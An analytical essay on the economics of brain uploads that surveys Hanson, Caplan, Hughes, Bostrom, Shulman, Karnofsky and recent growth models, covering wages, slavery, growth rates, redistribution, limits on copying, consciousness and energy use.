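Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes debated such laws by email in 2006, and a journal published the exchange the next year. Hughes had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg*. He proposed labor protections for uploads, including minimum wages, a 50-hour limit on the working week, and a rule reserving 30 percent of an upload's computing time for its own interests. Hanson answered that he had described a lightly regulated world because economists usually start with the simplest case, not because he recommended it.

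Hanson and Hughes disagreed less about the economics than their tone suggests. Hanson said that any law that raised upload wages far above the cost of hardware would prevent most uploads from existing, since employers would want far fewer of them at that price. Hughes agreed that such laws would reduce copying, and compared them to compulsory schooling, which took away much of the economic reason to have children. He saw no harm in less copying because people who don't exist have no rights. Hanson thinks that creating someone whose life is worth living is good, so he considers the missing uploads a loss, though not necessarily a decisive one.

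Hanson's stronger objection was that wage regulation would be hard to enforce. Suppose hardware costs $1 a year per upload, the law sets the wage at $100 a year, and an upload wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year. Secretly making 10,000 copies of himself would cost only $10,000 a year plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies wouldn't complain to the authorities. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload efficiently. Hanson doubted that regulation could ever raise upload wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. Hughes expected better technology to make inspection cheaper, but he agreed that it would take global governance.

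This objection depends heavily on Hanson's $1 figure. At today's estimated costs, an upload running at human speed would cost $350 million a year. Running 10,000 of them would take 200 million H100-equivalents, which is five times the forecast world stock for the end of 2026 and would be impossible to hide. If the cost halved every two years, it would take about 57 years to fall to $1. Governments would therefore have decades in which every upload needed a large, conspicuous data center, and limits on copying would be fairly easy to enforce during that time if the main countries agreed on them.

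### Would most uploads be slaves?

In Hanson's account, uploads decide for themselves whether to make copies. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, thinks their owners would decide. In a June 2016 review on Econlib, he asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". The following month, Caplan (2016) explained why he expected a large majority of uploads to be slaves in practice.

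Caplan claims that most people wouldn't see uploads as human, so the law wouldn't either. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies lived in, and they could enslave the copies without acting against their own interests. He thinks the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that an owner can't tell how much they are capable of. Copying would solve that problem, because an owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, record what they achieved, and then punish every later copy that did worse. The uploads wouldn't rebel, because their owners would have selected them for obedience. Caplan doesn't find this troubling, because he doubts that uploads would be conscious.

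In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. He argued that uploads are best compared with the few hundred most productive people alive today, who aren't motivated by fear of torture. Caplan objected in a 2016 rejoinder on Econlib that the research on this covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who weren't free to quit and feared execution, built a bomb quickly.

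That is only one case, as Caplan admits, and fear was hardly the scientists' only motive. The history of slavery gives broader evidence about people who couldn't leave. In his blog post *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson reports that owners treated slaves in complex jobs less harshly because harshness made them less productive. He adds that the most productive workers today aren't especially docile. Caplan argues that owners were mild because they lacked information about what each slave could do. An owner who threatened to kill every slave below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90 percent of them. But someone who owned a thousand copies of one person would know what each could do.

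Whether the owner would know depends on the work. An owner could easily set a fair quota for a thousand copies of a radiologist, because they can all read the same set of scans, but copies negotiating different contracts would be much harder to compare. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, added that if uploads ran at the speeds in *The Age of Em*, an owner who checked on them once a day would see them only every three or four years of their time. But djbinder expects early uploads to run at one to five times human speed, which would make the gap at most five days, so McCluskey's objection has little force for them.

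*Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson's summary of the dispute, points out that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned would either volunteer because they expected good treatment or be killed against their will. This is a good reason to think early uploads would start with contracts and promises. It's less reassuring about later copies, since a court that didn't regard uploads as people might not enforce promises made to them.

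Slavery would make little difference to the human lawyers in the earlier example, because they would be competing with the cost of an upload's hardware either way, but it would matter a great deal to the uploads if they could suffer. Hanson also argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. Once Ben has pushed the wage down to $25,000, an owner who enslaves an upload gains only the $5,000 that Ben would have kept. But when the first upload lawyers start work, the wage is still $100,000 and the owner gains $80,000 a year from each one. Slavery would be most profitable at the start, when laws to protect uploads might not yet exist.

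## How fast the economy could grow

Copying would also change how fast the economy can grow. Today factories can make machines quickly, but nobody can speed up the supply of people. In his 2012 talk, Hanson pointed out that a worker with a thousand machines isn't much more productive than one with five hundred. Extra machines soon stop paying for themselves, and growth then depends on better technology or more people. If factories could make workers too, investors could add workers and machines together.

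*Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, gave three reasons to expect faster growth. He thought skipping childhood and schooling could by itself easily double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would fall with the price of computing, which has long dropped much faster than the economy has grown. A faster-growing economy would also use and study more computers, so they would improve more quickly. None of this requires uploads to be cleverer than people. Hanson doubted that a lesser invention would be enough, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, while farming, mining and transport are each only a small part of the economy.

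### Hanson's model

Hanson had already put numbers on the idea in a paper he first drafted in 1998, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. His simplest model is

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Mᵍ

Y is the economy's output per year, and A is the general level of technology. L is labor, which includes people and any machines intelligent enough to replace them. M is the stock of ordinary computers, which help workers but can't replace them. K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly each input affects output. Hanson sets a at 0.25, so 1 percent more labor raises output by about 0.25 percent. He sets b at 0.5 and g at 0.02. The three add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 percent. He assumed these diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative.

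Three rates come from outside the model. General technology improves by 1 percent a year (t), the human population grows by 1.5 percent (n), and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year (p). As long as machine workers cost too much to be worth making, the steady growth rate of output is

(t + a × n + g × p) ÷ (1 − b − g)

With Hanson's numbers, the growth rate is (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) ÷ 0.48, or 4.3 percent a year, so output doubles every 16 years. Dividing by 0.48 roughly doubles the result. It accounts for people reinvesting some of the extra output in capital and computers, which raises output again.

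Once machine workers earn enough to repay their cost, investors buy them until they are no more profitable than other computers. Labor then gets cheaper as computers do, which is why wages fall in this model, and its supply no longer depends on the human population. The steady growth rate becomes

(t + (a + g) × p) ÷ (1 − a − b − g)

The growth rate is then (1 + 9.36) ÷ 0.23, or 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. The top of the fraction is five times as large as before, because falling computer prices now reduce the cost of labor as well. The bottom is about half as large, because people can now reinvest output in workers too.

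The first three rows of the table are Hanson's cases. The others put slower falls in computer prices into the same formula.

| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months |
| Some jobs stay human | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines can do every job, prices halve every 3 years | 31% | 26 months |
| Machines can do every job, prices halve every 4 years | 25% | 34 months |
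| Machines can do every job, prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |

The machine economy in the last row grows no faster than the human economy in the first, so almost all of the acceleration in this model comes from computers getting cheaper. Since the price of running an upload may halve only every three or four years, 25 to 31 percent is a fairer estimate for uploads than 45 percent.

In some ways the model is less conservative than it looks. It assumes that factories produce every kind of capital instantly and that nothing wears out. It also requires high investment. If people have logarithmic utility, which Hanson uses as an example, and discount the future by 2 percent a year, his equations imply that they would invest about 74 percent of all output.

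### Human jobs and learning by doing

The third row of the table covers services that customers want only from a person. Hanson assumes that human workers keep a fifth of labor's original weight in production, 0.05 out of 0.25. The economy then grows 31 percent a year, and human wages rise along with output because people receive a fixed share of it.

In another variant, technology improves through experience. General technology improves with the economy's cumulative output, and computers get cheaper as people gain experience with them. Hanson chose the strength of both effects to match the familiar doubling time of 16 years. If machines then take over 3.6 percent of labor's weight, lowering it from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls to 13 months. At a weight of 0.24, returns stop diminishing, so there is no steady growth rate and growth accelerates without limit.

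Hanson's variant is too sensitive to be a useful forecast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did 72 percent of the tasks in American private business in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. People would then have lost about a third of their remaining tasks, yet growth didn't surge. The estimate is rough because it relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated, but even a small fraction of that change would have set off runaway growth in the variant.

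### Forecasts from past growth eras

Hanson based his best-known forecast, an economy that doubles every few weeks, on economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years and found that three eras of steady growth fit the data well.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed compared with the era before |
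| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times the growth of animal brains |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If the next jump is as large as one of these, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A simpler version of the model, in which the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, gives a much wider range for the next era, from about 18 days to four years. The IEEE Spectrum article forecasts a doubling time of a week to a month, but its assumptions, a starting doubling time of 15 years and growth that becomes 60 to 250 times as fast, imply three weeks to three months.

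Hanson also used these eras to predict when growth would next speed up. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he reported a median prediction that the economy would switch around 2025 to doubling every one to two years, which means growing by 41 to 100 percent a year. World output grew by roughly 3 percent in 2025, and growth in 2026 was also far below 41 percent. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of growth models, also found no sign that growth was rising.

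Hanson had warned that the date was very uncertain, and his other forecasts from the time differ widely. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message he posted in June 1998, he said the switch might come within 50 years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published the same month, used a different method and put it about a century and a half away. One missed date doesn't refute forecasts that vary this much, but the variation also makes them of little use for planning.

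The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is a bigger problem. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling only about every 15 years. He attributed the difference to an unfinished transition from farming to industry, which he expected to reach its midpoint in 2020. His equation implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year at that midpoint, but actual growth has been closer to 3 percent. The transition may be slower than he thought, since Hanson found that his method predicted speeds better than dates. Using only data up to 1900, it gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the midpoint in 2060. Industry may also have already reached its top speed, in which case the two-week forecast is based on a doubling time for industry that is too short.

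*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that extending a trend in this way requires a causal model of what drives it. That seems right, especially with so few past jumps. Hanson's growth model has a mechanism, but its main result is a doubling time of 18 months, which is 34 to 60 times as long as the one he gets by extending the trend from past eras.

### Newer models of full automation

Trammell and Korinek begin with an economy in which machines can do anything a worker can, including build more machines. Output then grows exponentially even if technology never improves, because each generation of machines builds a larger one. If the machines also get better at building machines, the growth rate keeps rising.

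Land and other natural resources limit how fast the economy can grow. Following Hanson, Trammell and Korinek add an input that nobody can make more of. If it accounts for 5 percent of production, the steady growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. Technology that improved by 1 percent a year would then give growth of 20 percent, even without the rapid fall in computer prices that Hanson's model needs. Hanson's exponents leave 23 percent of production to inputs that people can't expand, so the same technological progress alone would give growth of only 4.3 percent. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on how much of production relies on things that nobody can manufacture. If machines can't substitute for natural resources at all, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people find ways to use those resources better. Trammell and Korinek think that limit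 is a long way off.

Savings are another limit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked how cheap a machine worker must be for output to grow by more than 30 percent a year, their definition of explosive growth. They assumed no technological progress and let the economy invest only a fixed share of its output. The condition they derived is

cost per worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

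where s is the share of output that people save. A society that saves 20 percent, about what Western countries have saved in the past, needs workers that cost no more than $15,000 each. This was also their estimate for an AI that does as much computing as a brain, using Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At ten times that figure, they thought explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices. Overall, they gave about even odds that widespread automation and then explosive growth would happen by 2100.

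*GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, combines more of these limits. In the model, investment buys chips and research, the resulting computing power automates a growing share of tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Building chips and factories too quickly raises their cost, and users of the model can add a fixed resource or limits on energy and heat. The costs of expanding chip production would also apply to uploads. The model's link between computing power and automation would not, because it assumes that AI systems learn to do more tasks as developers train them with more computing power. An upload would start with the skills of the person it was copied from, and extra computing power would mostly go to running more copies.

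### Bottlenecks

A hospital with instant, unlimited diagnoses would still need someone to turn patients in their beds. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". In their model, every task is essential and more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest tasks limit total output. They calculate that if machines did an unlimited amount of the mental work that now accounts for a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18 percent.

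They then simulate two rates of machine improvement. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have in American business generally. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than workers, as they have in the computer industry. Growth is close to 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income only means that the model breaks down, but even in this extreme case growth takes decades to accelerate.

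Erdil and Besiroglu are far more optimistic than Jones and Tonetti about partial automation. If machines do an unlimited amount of 90 percent of tasks, and the remaining tasks are hard to replace (an elasticity of substitution of one-third), Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives about a 32-fold increase in output, which would count as explosive growth if it happened in less than ten years. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives about a threefold increase for the same case. The results differ by exactly a factor of ten because Erdil and Besiroglu let everyone move into the remaining tenth of tasks, while Jones and Tonetti keep the amount of work on those tasks fixed.

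So it matters a lot whether displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. People would find this hard, since a lawyer can't become a nurse in a month. Uploads would fit Erdil and Besiroglu's assumption much better, because one upload could train as a nurse and a hospital could then run as many copies as it had robot bodies for. Uploads would also have roughly human abilities at almost every mental task, so once they were cheap enough they could take over many jobs at about the same time. Jones and Tonetti base their simulations on decades in which machines took over one kind of task after another, so their slower simulation probably understates how much cheap uploads would speed up growth. The remaining bottlenecks would mostly be robot bodies, natural resources, and customers who insist on a human.

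### Why uploads need cheap hardware

In all these models, investors can make more workers. Uploads would fit that assumption as well as any AI, but they differ in cost. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a central estimate of 20,000 H100s for one upload. At the $30,000 per chip that Erdil and Besiroglu use, the chips alone would cost $600 million, 40,000 times their $15,000 limit.

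Closing that gap would take 15.3 halvings in price, or about 31 years if prices halve every two years and 46 years if they halve every three. Matching the pay of a senior professional would take only 7.6 halvings. Uploads could therefore compete for the best-paid office jobs for 15 years or more while the economy as a whole grows at roughly its usual rate. An upload that did the work of ten average employees would shorten the wait by about 3.3 halvings.

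Trammell and Korinek note that machines can eventually replace people even if hardware prices don't fall, because rising wages make machines relatively cheaper. But if wages grew by 2 percent a year and hardware prices never fell, an upload that now costs 200 times as much as a senior professional would take almost 270 years to become competitive.

Even with cheap chips, an economy can't double in two weeks unless its chip factories, power plants and robots can too. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to transform physical production later and more slowly than it transforms thinking. In the forum version, they argue that AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years just by directing human workers better. Capable uploads could do the same. Tenfold growth in five years would mean a doubling time of about 18 months, close to the result of Hanson's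 model but much longer than the few weeks he estimated from past eras.

Rapid growth also wouldn't necessarily make anyone richer. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI systems' own consumption doesn't count as output, explosive growth requires each person to consume far more, which is harder than adding consumers. If statisticians counted uploads as consumers, an economy could double by doubling its number of uploads, even if each still earned just enough to pay for its hardware.

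## Whether the result would be abundance, and for whom

Post-scarcity is a condition in which most goods people want cost almost nothing to supply. People who predict that uploads would bring this about may mean that total output would soar, that the average person or upload would be rich, or that nothing anyone wants would be scarce. Output can soar while average income falls, because each copy of an upload is both another worker and another person to share the output.

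Suppose 10 billion people produce $100 trillion a year, or $10,000 each. If uploads then raise output 100-fold while copying raises the population 1,000-fold, to 10 trillion, average income falls by 90 percent, to $1,000. The table assumes that humans own enough capital to collect a tenth of the new output.

| Group | Number | Total income per year | Income each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans before uploads | 10 billion | $100 trillion | $10,000 |
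| Humans afterwards | 10 billion | $1,000 trillion | $100,000 |
| Uploads | 9.99 trillion | $9,000 trillion | about $900 |
| Humans and uploads together | 10 trillion | $10,000 trillion | $1,000 |

Humans would become ten times as rich, while uploads, who would make up 99.9 percent of the population, would each live on $900 a year and might spend most of it on chips and power. Hanson predicted this combination in 1994, with total wealth rising and wealth per copy falling. He didn't think it would be bad by the uploads' own standards, because they would have chosen many poorer copies over one richer one, much as parents today give up money and leisure to have children.

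Such a population is a long way off. At the estimated $350 million a year per upload, the entire output of even the enlarged economy would support only about 29 million uploads. If prices halved every two years, the cost would take about 37 years to fall to $900.

### What an upload could have almost free

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the optimistic case in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a 2021 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He points out that an upload experiences whatever signals its virtual environment sends, so hunger, cancer and debilitating pain would be optional. The software could also prevent people from punching each other by not transmitting the punches. Virtual housing would be cheap, as Hanson also expects, because simulating the scenery would probably take much less computing than simulating the brain.

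Travel would be cheap too, though not instant. An upload could move to another city as data, but sending its 3.5 petabytes over a link that carries a trillion bits a second would take almost eight hours, about as long as a flight across the Atlantic. It would be quicker for the upload to operate a robot body already in that city.

Karnofsky's uploads are "free from material need", except for the need for computing, which Hanson's uploads work 12 hours a day to pay for. Karnofsky and Hanson largely agree about the comforts uploads would have, so how pleasant their lives would be depends mostly on who pays for their computing.

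Computing time would stay scarce however much factories supplied. A rich person can eat only so much, but an upload can spend more money to run faster and so experience more each year. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect twice the money to buy nearly twice the experience until speeds approach the limits of the hardware. The computers also need energy and land. Status can't become plentiful, because copying a champion doesn't create more first places, though Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that poverty is less humiliating when nearly everyone is poor.

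Security might become scarcer than it is now. Hanson noted in 1994 that someone could torture an upload without leaving physical evidence, and that only those who could afford backups would be nearly immortal. Anyone with the power to stop an upload from feeling hunger can also threaten to make it hungry.

### Who would own the new wealth

Hanson thought ordinary people could "stop working, yet get richer and richer" if they held a broad mix of investments, including shares in firms that lend to uploads. Uploads would reduce what people could earn by working but raise the total value of land, shares and other capital, so these investors would gain more from their investments than they lost in wages.

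For this to work, a large part of upload wages must go to repaying loans. Hanson suggested that lenders could enforce repayment by refusing credit to any upload whose copy had deliberately defaulted. People would also have to diversify their assets before wages fell, perhaps by trading a fraction of their future earnings for mutual-fund shares. Hanson expected that some people would not do this and would then demand that politicians fix their mistake.

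Many people couldn't live off investments because they own almost nothing. A lawyer who wants to replace a $100,000 salary needs $2 million invested at 5 percent. If growth multiplied the value of investments 100-fold, savings of $20,000 would be enough, but someone with no savings would still have none.

The gains would also take time to arrive. Even if output doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model, a 100-fold increase would take ten years. Uploads might also compete with senior professionals for 15 years or more before economic growth speeds up noticeably. During that time, the lawyer would lose wages without a boom in her investments to make up for it.

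In his 2006 debate with Hanson, Hughes said the scenario frightened him even though he owned mutual funds, because "unaccountable elites" would still control his political institutions. He supported a basic income guarantee, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work. He also said he would welcome a plan to give mutual-fund shares to everyone in rich and poor countries, which would fill the main gap in Hanson's proposal.

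Hanson's tax on copies would fund payments to those who would otherwise lose. Wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than under a ban. He admitted in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, the policy would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

### Who counts as poor

When Hughes called for redistribution from rich to poor, Hanson asked him which group he meant. A million copies of one plumber, each earning $900 a year, are individually far poorer than a human living on $20,000, but as a family they earn $900 million. The human might also be closer to starving, since food and rent cost more than an upload's chips. In the transcript of the debate, both agree that such cases are difficult, but Hughes doesn't think he has to settle them before favoring a roughly equal society.

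Hanson leaned toward counting copies as separate people because they diverge quickly. Hughes's principle of taking from the rich "regardless of their number or instantiation" would then be very hard on humans. If everyone in the table received an equal share, each human would lose $99,000 a year and each upload would gain about $100. Few humans could live on the remaining $1,000 a year unless food and housing became much cheaper.

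*Em Redistribution*, a post Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias while finishing his book, predicts that including humans in the usual kind of redistribution would move money from humans to uploads overall. Governments might allow for the higher cost of keeping a human alive, but they might then encourage or even require people who receive aid to become uploads, including those who believe the scan would kill them.

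Hanson expected little redistribution among uploads, because wages near subsistence can't vary much. Some families of copies would be far larger than others, but governments have almost never taxed people for having many descendants. He thought wars might affect redistribution more than ideology would. The top American income tax rate rose from 15 to 67 percent in 1917, and over the last two centuries most big increases followed wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served. He called this weak evidence about uploads.

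### Limits on copying

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that a guaranteed minimum income would soon bankrupt any government that let uploads copy themselves without limit. A population that kept doubling would eventually outgrow its resources, even if it expanded in all directions at the speed of light.

The trouble would start when running an upload cost less than the payment it received. With a payment of $10,000 and running costs of $900, each new copy would yield a surplus of $9,100. Suppose 10 million uploads share a fund of $100 trillion with 10 billion humans, and the number of uploads doubles every month. The payment would fall from $10,000 to about $5,000 in ten months and to about $1,100 in thirteen. A shortage of chips would slow the copying, but the surplus would help pay for more chips.

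Paying people according to need wouldn't solve the problem. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year, so a fund that tried to do the most good would pay mainly for digital minds.

Shulman and Bostrom ask what governments would do if humans could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Governments would surely limit the practice, perhaps by rationing permits or making parents post a bond large enough to support each child. They conclude that similar rules for digital minds needn't be discriminatory.

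At $900 a year, a bond guaranteeing a copy 50 years of running time would cost $45,000, while the hardware for an hour's work costs about ten cents. Nobody would post that bond for a copy needed for only an hour. Karnofsky suggests that temporary copies could retire to a pleasant virtual life at very low speed. If a hundred retirees took turns on the same chips and were kept in ordinary storage the rest of the time, each one's bond would fall to about $450 plus storage. That is still far more than an hour's work is worth, so a serious guarantee would probably end most of the short-lived copying described in *The Age of Em*.

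Delaying uploads might make inequality worse. Hanson argued that computers would get cheaper during the delay, so the first few dozen uploads could run faster and copy themselves more widely before anyone else could compete. But their advantage also depends on scanning being expensive. If scanning got cheaper too, more people could be uploaded at the start, and the delay might make the outcome fairer.

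### Property or persons

Laws on taxes and copying assume that uploads have some legal standing. The *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky's companion to his essay, describes a fairly optimistic transition in which regulators act early and make uploads legal persons. Each upload begins with some money and a prepaid server contract that lasts at least until 100 years after the original person's birth. The server's owner can't significantly change the upload's surroundings without its consent and must stop running it if it asks. Copies have the same rights and owe nothing to the person they came from.

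Karnofsky contrasts this with a rule that lets anyone who owns a server run anything on it. People could then experiment on copies, force them to work, or publish them for anyone to abuse. He doesn't claim that the better rules are likely, and his essay assumes that uploads have human rights.

Hanson also opposed treating uploads as property, because he thought it would make humans less safe. Slaves and other segregated classes have often rebelled, he wrote, but short people don't band together to kill tall people, because the two groups live and work together. He thought the best protection for humans would be to let uploads live among them and use the same banks, courts and markets.

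In his review on Econlib, Caplan found this argument much weaker than it looks. If uploads live through many generations in each human year, even a small risk of expropriation per generation adds up. He supposed a 0.5 percent chance per generation, which over about 100 generations a year comes to roughly 40 percent annually. The result depends almost entirely on how fast uploads run. At five times human speed, a 25-year generation lasts five calendar years, and the same assumption gives a risk of about 0.1 percent a year. Caplan himself expected uploads to be too docile to rebel, which would leave humans "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge".

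### Minds that benefit more than humans do

Even a government that protected everyone's rights would have to decide whose needs come first. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that its gains outweigh their losses. Because utilitarianism aims at the greatest total well-being, it seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster.

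An ordinary upload would already have some of these advantages, because it could live cheaply and run fast. Editing could add others. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain stronger than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers wouldn't have to keep that imbalance. They might also remove the boredom that makes people tire of good things.

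Shulman and Bostrom include rapid copying among the ways to create super-beneficiaries. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this confuses a single mind whose claims outweigh a human's with a group of minds whose claims outweigh a human's only when combined. The distinction matters for policy because a limit on copying would limit the size of the group but would not affect a single mind that gets a thousand times as much happiness from each dollar as a human does.

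As a compromise, Shulman and Bostrom consider giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent. Someone who cares only about total well-being would get 99.99 percent of what they want. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might also find this at least 90 percent as good as having everything, because total resources would be so large.

If output grew 100-fold, as in the table, 0.01 percent of it would give each human $100 a year. Output would have to grow 10,000-fold for that share to keep humans at their original $10,000. At 100-fold growth they would need 1 percent, which would still leave 99 percent for everyone else. A small share could therefore still be enough, but the human share would have to start much higher and shrink only as the economy grew.

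The bargain would be harder to keep than to make, because digital minds would soon outnumber humans and might outvote them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. Part of their defense is that programmers who design a mind must give it some preferences, and there may be no natural default. That defense works badly for uploads, because they start with the preferences of the person whose brain was scanned, and changing those would be much closer to brainwashing than choosing preferences for a new mind.

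### What competition could remove

In a 2004 paper, Bostrom considers whether a rich society of uploads would still contain anything worth having. In one of his two scenarios, workers give up humor, friendship, art and play because these activities no longer help them compete. Even if the workers were conscious and the economy enormous, they might be left with only constant, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

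Play can show off a person's qualities, as a peacock's tail does for the bird, but Bostrom doubts that this would preserve it among uploads. Many such displays serve to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. Uploads might also have more efficient ways to prove their worth. An auditor could inspect an upload's mind directly, much as a bank checks an applicant's accounts rather than their watch.

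In his other scenario, the minds themselves disappear. Engineers learn to separate the parts of an uploaded brain that handle arithmetic, language or planning, and to connect them to parts of other brains. Uploads begin to rent these modules when they need them. An upload that insisted on doing its own arithmetic would gradually lose business to competitors that rented the module. Eventually there might be great wealth and advanced technology but nobody conscious to benefit from them.

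This might not happen if modules work well only with the brain they came from. A language module might need so much adjustment to fit a new planning module that whole, roughly human minds would remain the most efficient arrangement. Bostrom thinks nobody has good grounds for confidence either way. He presents both scenarios as reasons to doubt that progress will automatically turn out well, without predicting either.

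Bostrom's preferred remedy is to tax such outsourcing and subsidize minds that still enjoy their lives, which would cost less than a ban. A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, so he argues that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making authority at the highest level, could sustain the policy. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. Bostrom acknowledges that creating one could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Karnofsky similarly worries that the ruler of a virtual world could program it to reset itself whenever someone else was about to take power, though the same software could also permanently protect human rights.

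### Whether uploads would be conscious

In the example with 10 trillion inhabitants, how good the economy is depends on whether uploads have experiences. If they do, nearly everyone who can benefit from the economy lives on $900 a year. If they don't, only the 10 billion humans can benefit, and the economy is a great success because they have $100,000 each.

Karnofsky argues that accurate uploads would be conscious. He imagines having his neurons replaced one at a time with devices that send exactly the same signals. His behavior would never change, so he would never remark that his experience was fading, and he concludes that it wouldn't fade. He also cites a survey in which 56.5 percent of philosophers accepted physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical, and 27.1 percent rejected it. He expects the vast majority of physicalists to agree with him about uploads, based on his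 own impression of the field.

The thought experiment shows that an upload would say it was conscious. An upload without experiences would say so too, because it would be designed to behave the same way, so its testimony can't settle whether it is conscious. Still, anyone who rejects that testimony has to explain why their own should count for more, when the same pattern of signals produces both. It is therefore reasonable to assume, provisionally, that a faithful emulation is conscious, and that is a good reason to give it legal protection.

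Karnofsky's argument relies on the computer performing the same information processing as the brain. It gives much less support to the claim that a distilled upload, which reaches similar answers through different processing, would be conscious. Yet competition would favor distilled uploads if they were much cheaper to run. A law firm that switched to distilled lawyers would cut its costs, but it couldn't tell from the quality of their contracts whether it had replaced conscious workers with unconscious ones.

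## What uploads would do to energy use, land and climate

Replacing people with uploads might leave more room for nature, since uploads wouldn't eat, commute or heat homes, but nobody appears to have published an argument for this with figures. Ulrich, in *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, an undated article for the Carboncopies Foundation, says uploads would need electricity and materials for hardware, but no food, water or breathable air. Ulrich expects them to mine asteroids and build solar arrays instead of damaging the Earth. Strout (1994), in *Ecology of the Future*, imagined uploads building places in space where biological people could live. If enough people moved there, the Earth could recover as a "wildlife preserve". He also considered that uploads might care little about the environment and colonize the oceans or clear the rain forests.

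The largest saving would be land, but only if there were fewer people to feed. Farming takes up almost half of the world's habitable land, about 0.6 hectares per person, while the computers that run uploads can be stacked in a tall building. A destructive scan reduces the number of people who eat by one, however many copies are made afterwards. If a thousand copies take the jobs of a thousand lawyers, the lawyers stop commuting and their offices can close, but they still need food and heated homes.

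### How much power one upload needs

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 2.4 kilowatts per person, for everything from heating to steel. An upload running on 20,000 H100s, each drawing up to 700 watts, would need up to 14 megawatts. That is about 5,800 times the average person's share of all energy use and 700,000 times the 20 watts a brain uses.

GPUs account for only about 40 percent of the power in AI data centers, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so one upload would need 35 megawatts in total. Better cooling will reduce this somewhat. NVIDIA says that cooling and other overheads add 25 percent to the power its Blackwell systems need, but only 10 percent for the newer Vera Rubin systems. The 14 megawatts for the GPUs may also be too high, because 700 watts is a chip's maximum and chips draw less while waiting for data.

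Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite a slower doubling, every 2.7 years, for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs, which is closer to what brain models use. The table shows how long it would take at each pace for an upload's power use to match the average person's 2.4 kilowatts.

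| What the estimate counts | Power | Doublings needed | Years, if efficiency doubles every 2 years | Every 2.7 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 chips alone | 14 MW | 12.5 | 25 | 34 |
| 20,000 chips and the rest of the data center | 35 MW | 13.8 | 28 | 37 |
| 40,000 chips (no pruning) and the rest of the data center | 70 MW | 14.8 | 30 | 40 |

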